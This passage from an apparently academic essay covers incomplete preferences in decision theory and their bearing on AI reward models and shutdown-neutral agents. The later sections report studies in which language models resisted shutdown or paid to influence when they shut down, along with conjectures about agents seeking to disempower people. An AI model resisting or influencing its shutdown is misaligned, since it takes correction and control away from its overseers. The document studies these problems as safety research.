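Let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y some poison. The apple and the orange are each better than the poison in every way. When one outcome is better than another in every way, there is no gap between them, and it is hard to see why anyone should care which side of the coin brings the better one. So the apple and the poison are swappable, and so are the orange and the poison. It follows that the apple and the orange are swappable, even if there is a gap between them. The same argument applies to A and B, so Plain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives B on heads and A on tails. Sweetened is better than that lottery whether the coin lands heads or tails.

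The argument assumes swappability only for pairs without gaps, where Hare's case gives no reason to doubt it. This is a reply to the objection that the argument almost assumes its conclusion, since swapping is itself a kind of stochastic reasoning. Someone who denies that A and B are swappable must also deny that at least one of them is swappable with the poison, unless they reject transitivity or the Sure-Thing Principle. The Sure-Thing Principle is more open to doubt than transitivity, because many people's preferences about risk violate it for reasons unrelated to gaps.

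Lederman has a simpler objection to Recognition. He imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks and often can't say how many of one would make up for losing some of the other. Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, so that (0, 0) is what she has now. Holding either good fixed, each extra unit of the other is worth the same to her, and she is neutral about risk. She is offered two bets on the same coin:

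| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marbles | (0, −2) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

Since each bet involves only one good, she should value it at its average. The marbles bet is worth one marble, and the matchsticks bet is worth nothing. But however the coin lands, she can't rank the two prizes, so Recognition allows her to take the matchsticks bet.

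The best-developed theory that supports Recognition has even stranger results. Hare described this theory but did not accept it. It allows Mira to use a different utility function for each side of the coin. Suppose she is offered a bet that wins her 100 marbles on heads and loses her one on tails. If she gives each marble a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, the bet has an expected value of (0.1 − 0.999)/2, or about −0.45, so she may refuse it. This seems a good reason to reject Recognition.

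### Lederman's conflict

Stochastic dominance does not settle every choice of this kind. Suppose Mira can keep what she has or toss a coin for (4, −2) or (−2, 4), and that she ranks neither of these prizes above or below (0, 0). The toss gives her an average of one extra matchstick and one extra marble, and she would prefer a sure gain of that size to what she has. But however the coin lands, she will get something she doesn't prefer to what she has.

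Expected multi-utility, on which a lottery is better if it has higher expected utility on every function in a set, favours the toss. Suppose each function gives a matchstick a weight of a and a marble a weight of b, both positive. The expected value of the toss is

½(4a − 2b) + ½(4b − 2a) = a + b,

which is always above zero, the value of what she has. The balanced life C in the earlier example was a case of the same kind, since an even chance of A or B was better than C although neither A nor B was.

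The toss violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. This principle is weaker than Recognition because it ignores which state an outcome occurs in. It allows Sweetened to be better than Plain, since A+ is better than A.

Lederman supports Negative Dominance with an imagined case. We first offer Mira a choice of (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), and she can't rank any of them. We then replace the last two with a coin toss between them, and she clearly prefers the toss to (0, 0). She has no special liking for coin tosses, so it is hard to see where this preference comes from. Lederman also notes that the average leaves out how the goods are combined. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, but it gives her either a lot of both goods or a loss of both.

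Mira's behaviour is less bizarre under the stricter rule from the last section, which permits an option only if it is best on some function. Whatever the weights, (4, −2) or (−2, 4) has a higher value than (0, 0), so the rule excludes (0, 0) from the three-way choice too. Lederman rejects this rule because it still permits (0, 0) when only one of the other two options is available.

### Why Independence is to blame

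Someone could keep Negative Dominance by refusing to average lotteries whose prizes differ in both goods. But Lederman proves that averaging follows from weaker assumptions. He assumes that Mira values a lottery at its average if its prizes differ in only one good, that more of either good is better if she has no less of the other, and that her ranking satisfies Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. The proof goes as follows:

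1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, an even mixture of these two lotteries is also exactly as good as (0, 0). It gives a 1/4 chance of each of the four prizes.
3. Improve two of the prizes by replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). The new lottery is better than (0, 0).
4. Two of its prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is exactly as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
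5. By Independence, the whole lottery is therefore exactly as good as the toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the toss is better than (0, 0), which contradicts Negative Dominance.

The conflict arises even if Mira accepts some trade-offs. Suppose she thinks one good can count at most twice as much as the other. Then (4, −3) and (−3, 4) are still unranked against (0, 0), because (4, −3) is worth 5 if matchsticks count double and −2 if marbles do. A toss between them averages (½, ½), so the conflict remains. Lederman shows that it also remains if each extra marble matters less than the last or if Mira dislikes risk, as long as she still satisfies Independence.

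The conflict arises only if Mira is unable to rank some trades that give up marbles for matchsticks and also some that give up matchsticks for marbles. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied preferences that don't meet this condition in 2008, but it would be odd for someone to be unsure about trades in only one direction.

Lederman also shows that someone who keeps Negative Dominance and rejects Independence can still have a fairly strong theory. On this theory, stochastic dominance holds, and a lottery is exactly as good as its average whenever all its prizes are ranked against each other. Mira should therefore accept the toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), because one prize is better than the other. The theory doesn't value the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) at its average, because those prizes are unranked.

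It must reject some step of the proof, and Lederman thinks step 5 is the most plausible one to reject. But he admits he can't explain why Independence should fail there. The usual reason for rejecting Independence is that people may reasonably dislike risk. That reason doesn't help here, because most people who accept it think being neutral about risk is also reasonable, and Mira is risk-neutral.

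### Salary and holidays

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead, and give an example in which violating it seems sensible. You have a job offer and can choose how your employer will pay you:

| Option | Salary | Days of leave |
|---|---|---|
| Plain package | $160,000 | 35 |
| Mystery package, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Mystery package, tails | $200,000 | 5 |

The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and leave linearly, you would presumably prefer the plain package, which is better than this average in both respects. But you may not prefer it to either of the packages you could get from the toss. One criticism of Negative Dominance is that it reflects an "overall-ranking fetish", because it makes you care whether one outcome is better overall, in addition to caring about the salary and leave that make it better.

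The example is persuasive, but that may be partly because the better option is also the safe one. If the plain package offered only $140,000 and 25 days, the mystery package would be better on average in both respects. By the same reasoning, you would then have to take it, even though you would not prefer either of its outcomes to the plain package. Many people will find this conclusion much less obvious. If they do, either they are less neutral about risk than the example assumes, or Negative Dominance has some appeal.

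If Mira accepts the toss twice, there is a one-half chance that the coin lands once each way and leaves her with two more of each good, so Negative Dominance no longer rules out that the pair of tosses is better than keeping what she has. If she accepts it 100 times, she will end up with more marbles and more matchsticks unless the coin lands the same way at least 67 times, which has a probability below 0.1%. Negative Dominance is compatible with accepting each toss, but also with refusing every one and so missing an almost certain gain. The friends with their pizzas likewise did worse when they treated each evening separately.

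Francis and Gustafsson also mention a case from population ethics. Suppose that populations A and B have a higher quality of life than C, but A is smaller than C and B is larger by the same number of people. If quality and size are hard to weigh against each other, perhaps neither A nor B is better than C. But an even chance of A or B seems better than C, because it has the same expected size and guarantees a higher quality of life.

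### When several people are affected

So far the argument has relied on averaging different goods. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, found a conflict with Negative Dominance that does not need any numbers. Suppose a coin decides the careers of Ann and Ben:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One of Each | Ann gets A, Ben gets B | Ann gets B, Ben gets A |
| Same Career | Ann gets A+, Ben gets A | Both get B |

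In both lotteries, Same Career and One of Each, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of being a writer or a doctor, but Ann would be a slightly more successful writer in Same Career. Personal Good, the principle that a lottery is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's the same, therefore implies that Same Career is better. But having one writer and one doctor seems neither better nor worse than having two writers or two doctors, and Ann's slight extra success does not change this. If so, no outcome of Same Career is at least as good as any outcome of One of Each, and Negative Dominance implies that Same Career is not better.

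The argument needs two further assumptions. One is that if two lives are unranked, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person has. The other is that some small improvement or worsening leaves the relevant outcomes unranked. Someone might deny the second by saying that the outcome with A+ and A is better than the one with A and B, because it is better for Ann and not worse for Ben. Tarsney and colleagues answer that such reasoning leads to cycles. If the three columns of the lotteries G₁, G₂ and G₃ above stand for three people instead of three states, each outcome is better for one person than the next outcome in the cycle, and worse for nobody.

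The argument also works if B stands for not existing. We then compare a lottery in which exactly one of two people exists with a lottery in which both exist or neither does. So the argument applies to anyone who thinks that adding a person at some level creates a gap, as the critical-range view implies. Lederman and colleagues used a similar example with three people. Replacing Ann and Ben with two groups gives an argument against many other gaps, such as those that arise when greater total wellbeing conflicts with equality.

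The title of the 2024 version refers to Hare's paper "Take the Sugar". The latest version, revised in April 2025 and renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, relies on the same two central principles. It concludes that they rule out gaps between lives and many but not all gaps between outcomes.

### Ways out and what they cost

One way to keep gaps is to reject Personal Good, and Bader has said that he would do so. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it. Suppose one lottery puts Ann and Ben both at level 1 on heads and both at level 0 on tails, while another puts one of them at 1.1 and the other at 0, depending on the coin. Personal Good favours the unequal lottery because it gives each of them slightly better prospects. One might also doubt that a lottery can be good for a person at all, since nobody benefits from how their life might have gone. But neither reason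 has much to do with gaps. Tarsney and colleagues can also change their example by making an outcome of One of Each slightly worse, instead of improving one of Same Career, so that equality does not count against the lottery that Personal Good favours. And rejecting Personal Good doesn't help Mira, who is choosing only for herself.

Someone who rejects gaps can keep all the principles about lotteries, but must either accept that one more favourable review could settle the choice between writing and medicine or explain why it only seems not to. Tarsney and colleagues add that in some settings with infinitely many people, any ranking that meets fairly weak conditions either has gaps or is impossible to state because it has no finite description.

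Gaps between lotteries would be hard to keep too, for example gaps that come from reasonable disagreement about how cautious to be. Tarsney and colleagues argue that if outcomes have a complete ranking, so do lotteries with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities. They assume stochastic dominance, Personal Good, transitivity and a principle that we can match any outcome with an equally good one made up of different people. The argument has three steps:

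1. Divide each lottery into the same number of equally likely states, and replace the people so that nobody exists in more than one state of a lottery.
2. Move everyone in a lottery into a single state and leave its other states empty. This changes nobody's prospects, so by Personal Good the lottery is exactly as good as before.
3. The two lotteries now differ only in that one state, so comparing them amounts to comparing two outcomes.

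It also seems odd to use principles about gambling to decide whether a writer's life can be unranked against a doctor's. Lederman compares this to money. A bundle of dollar bills is worth more if it contains more bills, even if nobody can agree on how much various casino bets are worth. Similarly, the ranking of lives could have gaps even if this makes the ranking of lotteries over lives badly behaved. He therefore takes his puzzle about Mira as only weak evidence against gaps. Lederman (2025), in *Pareto for the People*, reports joint work with Jeremy Goodman that uses a principle of impartiality to argue for gaps between possible situations. Their argument does not require gaps between levels of individual wellbeing.

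Tarsney and colleagues think that most believers in gaps will find it more natural to reject Negative Dominance. They offer an independent reason to suspect that it or Personal Good is not true everywhere, because the two can conflict without any gaps if a lottery has infinitely many outcomes. Suppose that a first group of one person exists for certain, and that each further group is twice as large as the one before and exists with a probability of 2/3 if the previous group does. In one lottery, the last group to exist is at level −1 and everyone else is at level 1. In another, the last group is at level 1 and everyone else is at level −1:

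| Groups that exist | Probability | Total if the last group is at −1 | Total if the last group is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 people | 2/9 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 people | 4/27 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −3 + 4 = 1 |

The pattern continues without end. Anyone who exists has only a 1/3 chance of being in the last group, so everyone has better prospects if the last group is the one at −1. Personal Good therefore implies that this lottery is better. But its total is certain to be −1, while the other lottery's total is certain to be 1. On the total view, Negative Dominance implies that it cannot be better. This conflict weakens the case for rejecting gaps on the basis of both principles, though it doesn't show which principle is false, or that either fails when there are only finitely many outcomes.

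Someone who gives up Negative Dominance can keep a weaker version of it. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of filling the gaps, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Same Career passes this test. If we fill the gaps so that A is at least as good as B, the outcome with A+ and A is better than the outcome with one writer and one doctor. If we fill them so that B is better than A, the outcome with two doctors is better. Mira's toss also passes. Her two prizes have values of 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a, which add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one of them is above zero whatever the weights.

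This suits the vagueness view particularly well, because on that view one of Mira's prizes is better than what she has, although it is indeterminate which one, so her preference for the toss is understandable. It also suits the parity view if every permissible ranking is complete, since everyone with a permissible ranking would prefer one of the prizes to what Mira has. If the prizes are incomparable, no permissible ranking puts either of them above what she has, and the completed rankings describe preferences that nobody ought to have.

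Believers in incomparability therefore need another explanation of why a lottery can be better when none of its outcomes is. In the case of Ann and Ben, they can say that each person's interests matter more fundamentally than an outcome's overall value, and that Same Career is better for Ann and no worse for Ben. Lederman points out that this explanation doesn't work for Mira's case, because marbles and matchsticks have no interests. There they would have to say, as Francis and Gustafsson do, that a better chance of what makes outcomes good is itself a reason to choose a lottery, even one that can't lead to a better outcome.

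## Training and deploying AI systems whose objectives have gaps

Developers seldom write an AI system's objective function by hand. To train a language model, they usually show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a single score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so the reward model ranks every pair of answers, even if a judge thinks that neither answer is better and that they aren't equal either.

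### Reward models and torn judges

The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a judge chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring answer becomes more likely to win as the gap grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that fitting the scores amounts to logistic regression on score differences, and that one can use the formula without believing that human values really lie on one scale.

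Suppose a patient asks about a worrying diagnosis. Answer A is kind but vague, and answer B is precise but blunt. Answer A+ is A without one clumsy sentence. A judge is torn between kindness and precision, so when she has to choose between A and B, she picks each half the time. She does the same with A+ and B, but she picks A+ over A 90% of the time.

If the data contain only her choices between A and B and between A+ and A, the reward model gives A and B the same score and A+ a higher one. It then predicts that she will choose A+ over B 90% of the time. This is the mistake that the small-improvement test exposes, because the model has recorded a torn judge as an indifferent one. Adding her choices between A+ and B in equal numbers doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A:

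| Choice | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model now places B between the two versions of A, so one clumsy sentence determines whether it favors kindness or precision. More data of the same kind would not help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether any scores fit a set of choices exactly. The test adds up the logarithms of the odds of each choice around a cycle of comparisons, and such scores exist only if the sum is zero for every cycle. Here the sum is ln 9 + 0 + 0, or about 2.2, so no scores fit these choices exactly. Practitioners fit the formula whether or not their data pass the test.

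*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a more flexible formula, which can predict an even split between answers with different scores. It can fit this judge: for example, A, B and A+ could score 0, 1 and 2, with an even split whenever two scores differ by 1 or less. But if we add B+, a slightly better version of B, the formula fails for the same reason as intervals.

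Forced choices also hide why a judge's answers are evenly split. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast a choice between saving your mother and 1,000 people with a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. You may be unable to decide in either case, but only the first involves a conflict. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Some priorities can't show up in single comparisons, such as wanting a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately, because what the rule should do in one case depends on what it does in the others.

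A system that misreads a judge who is torn between options could also become less willing to defer to her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that assumes she has a complete ranking, because she may choose differently the next time. In their model, a system will always defer to a fully rational person, but if she seems less than rational, it will stay under her supervision only if it also tracks its uncertainty about what she wants.

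### Eckersley's advice

Eckersley noticed that some systems let people say they are unsure or indifferent. But these systems still build a complete ranking, treating "unsure" as no information and "indifferent" as a sign that the options are about equally good. Neither interpretation fits a judge who is torn between the options. Learning an objective from people therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems if the result is still a complete ranking.

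He advises machine learning researchers against using completely ordered objectives in high-stakes systems, such as autonomous weapons, tools that assess the risk posed by criminal defendants, or software that allocates doctors' time. He thinks there should always be some cases in which such systems are uncertain about the best action.

A complete ranking need not lead to bad choices, though, because maximising a one-way function always selects a maximal option. But a system with such an objective doesn't indicate when the choice was open. If it gives a liver to one patient because of a lead of 0.01 points, the hospital can't tell whether that patient had the stronger claim or whether the doctors should have discussed the case. Eckersley's advice is therefore most convincing where someone could act on a warning that the choice is open.

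He lists six things a system could do when it meets a gap, none of them ideal. One is to treat the options as equally good. This is harmless for a single choice, but if the system stores the tie as part of its objective, any small improvement to one option will decide the next choice. Choosing at random avoids this and doesn't systematically favour one value over another. But a system that picks afresh each time may end up with something worse than an option it turned down, so it also needs a memory rule like Thornley's. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that picking at random partly releases the chooser from responsibility. This matters for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, but hardly at all for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

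Doing nothing is also an option with consequences. If nobody receives the liver, it soon becomes useless, which is worse than giving it to either patient. A system should therefore do nothing only if that is a maximal option.

Asking a person takes time, and as Wang points out, a self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be dangerous and pointless. The person may also be no more able than the system to rank the options. In that case, her answer settles what to do and who is responsible, but it is not evidence that one option is better, so developers should not treat it as such in training data.

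Searching for a clearly better action is the most attractive of the six options, because it may make the gap irrelevant. Further investigation helps if the system only lacks information, but it won't close a real gap. It therefore seems sensible for the system to search and investigate for as long as the stakes justify, then ask someone with the authority to decide, and pick at random only when there is no time to ask or little depends on the choice.

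Eckersley also proposes two unproven conjectures about power. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will adopt subgoals of disempowering other agents in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents whose objectives are uncertain will not adopt such subgoals unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

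The second conjecture is only partly reassuring, because money and control are useful for almost any purpose. Disabling a rival may therefore score higher on every function in a multi-utility set, in which case the objective would have no gap to restrain the agent. Eckersley's exception allows for this, but many of the cases that people worry about may fall under that exception.

### Keeping several objectives apart

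In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns from several rewards at once, such as safety and speed. Wang describes two main approaches. Developers can combine the rewards into a weighted sum, which restores a complete ranking, or they can find the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used the second approach for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted trade-offs between objectives such as total deaths and regional fairness, and left the final choice to policymakers.

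Wang objects that the frontier doesn't identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, if one of the objectives is cake. The frontier treats the objectives as a multi-utility set, which amounts to allowing every possible trade-off between them.

Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option first, the system prefers it, and if their rankings differ, the choice is hard. This implements Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible rankings, and it passes the small-improvement test, but Wang has not tried it out. Rankings can also differ out of ignorance, because the reward models have too little data. More data should reduce those differences but not the ones that come from different permissible weights. Somebody also has to decide which weights are permissible.

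Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for several rankings in the choices of seven existing language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each choice follows one of several rankings, drawn at random. Such a mixture could describe the torn judge, who might go by kindness half the time and by precision the other half.

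The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For the runaway car, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for a group of human respondents.

But having several rankings does not necessarily mean that a model's objective has gaps. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 rankings for the populations of cities, where only one ranking is correct, so its inconsistency must come from ignorance or conflicting rules of thumb. The highest estimates are also the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five.

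### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He therefore proposes an agent that has neither preference. Its preferences would have gaps between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. It would still have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that it does its work well.

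These gaps are persistent because no improvement to a longer trajectory would make the agent prefer it to a shorter one. If the agent ranks all trajectories of the same length against each other, the trajectories also form classes of the kind for which Petersen showed that trammelling is limited.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for training such agents, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested it more widely. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It goes through the same grid many times, and in run i the reward for a coin of value c is

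λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes any advantage of the longer trajectory, even if its coin is much more valuable. The other factor discourages repeating the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, the factor is 0.9 for the long trajectory and about 1.11 for the short one.

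The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in the time it has.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applied the scheme to two language models, which chose between descriptions of shorter and longer tasks. In the table, neutrality is 1 if an agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that it collects, given the length it chose. The comparison is with ordinary training for the grid agents and with the original models for Qwen and Llama:

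| System | Neutrality without the scheme | Neutrality with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The more important test is whether an agent will pay to influence its shutdown. In one example, a model is writing a speech for a mayor:

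| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence it | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

Influencing shutdown raises the expected score but makes the speech worse whenever shutdown comes, so a neutral agent should refuse to do it. The original Qwen chose to influence shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and the original Llama with an average probability of 0.42. These probabilities fell to 0.30 and 0.23 after training with the scheme, although neither model had trained on lotteries.

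This is encouraging, but a model that influences its shutdown three times in ten is not reliably neutral. In control tests, Llama also tended not to influence shutdown even when this would have improved the speech at both lengths. It may have partly learned to leave shutdown alone, rather than to have no preference about it.

Neutrality also requires more than gaps. An expected multi-utility representation would leave the two options in the table unranked. Because every long trajectory is unranked against every short one, some function ranks even the worst long trajectory above the best short one. If each point of score counts equally, that function also gives a higher value to the option with the greater chance of a late shutdown, despite the lost point. A neutral agent must therefore violate Independence or another axiom behind that representation. Thornley derives neutrality from the separate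 principle that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much, because an agent can often do more good in a longer trajectory. In one of the training tasks, a policy memo can score 7 in the standard time or 10 with an extension. A neutral agent asks for the extension only half the time, so it averages 8.5 instead of 10, and this loss would grow without limit as the value of the extension increased. The usefulness scores don't measure the loss, because they compare the agent only with others given the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but have yet to test Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense.

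Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary, because a request to shut down may change what an agent believes or wants. He cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that asking for another maths problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

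Clear instructions may therefore be enough for some models. But Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose values have gone wrong, which may not care what people ask. It is less clear that training could make a badly misaligned agent reliably neutral. Cullen and colleagues accept that this might be as hard as giving it the right values, though the length of a trajectory is easy to observe and reward.

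Benavoli and colleagues prefer to give shutdown instructions lexical priority over the agent's other tasks. This avoids the random choice between lengths, but under risk it has the same problem as other lexical views, because tiny changes in the probability that the agent will later disobey would determine nearly all of the agent's choices.

### Are language models' preferences complete?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models have coherent value systems, which emerge without anyone designing them. Chawla and colleagues point out that this work fitted a single noisy score to each outcome. Fitting such a model can show that a complete ranking predicts choices fairly well, but the model can't represent a gap.

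Even a direct measure of completeness may miss gaps in a model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that can't rank two options still gets a perfect score if it always names one of them.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral. Excluding these answers made the models' stated rankings better predictors of their choices in specific dilemmas, where they still had to pick one of two actions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Many of the preferences that models state when they have no neutral option therefore seem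 to be noise.

That is good evidence against treating every forced choice as a preference, but weaker evidence of gaps. "Depends" may be the right answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since it matters more in some cases and less in others. "Equal preference" could mean a tie, and Mahajan and colleagues did not test whether slightly improving one option would break it.

Models may not use a neutral answer correctly even when they are given one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of someone's preferences and had to work out what that person would choose. They almost never answered "can't decide" when the description left two options incomparable, even when it was in plain language. Because the task tested reasoning about other people's preferences, it doesn't show whether the models' own preferences have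 gaps.

One forced choice can't reveal a gap, but a series of them can at least rule out a tie. If a single score with random noise explains someone's choices, and x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z, whichever is higher. The torn judge breaks this rule. She chooses A+ over A 90% of the time and A over B half the time, so she should choose A+ over B at least 90% of the time, but she chooses it only half the time.

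In nearly all their tests, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than noise could explain. But they checked the rule only with the items ranked by overall success. For the judge's three answers, that ranking is A+, B, A, and the rule holds. The study's measure can therefore miss the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect. An experimenter could check for that pattern directly by improving one option slightly and repeating all three comparisons many times.

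Even then, the result could be due to ignorance. A model might have the information that a city has grown by a thousand people but too little to tell whether it is larger than a city on another continent. It would then choose like the torn judge, even though one city must be larger or the two must be the same size. Wang concludes that choices alone can't identify incommensurability. They can rule out a tie, but to rule out ignorance, the experimenter would also have to give the model the relevant facts and see whether the pattern remains.
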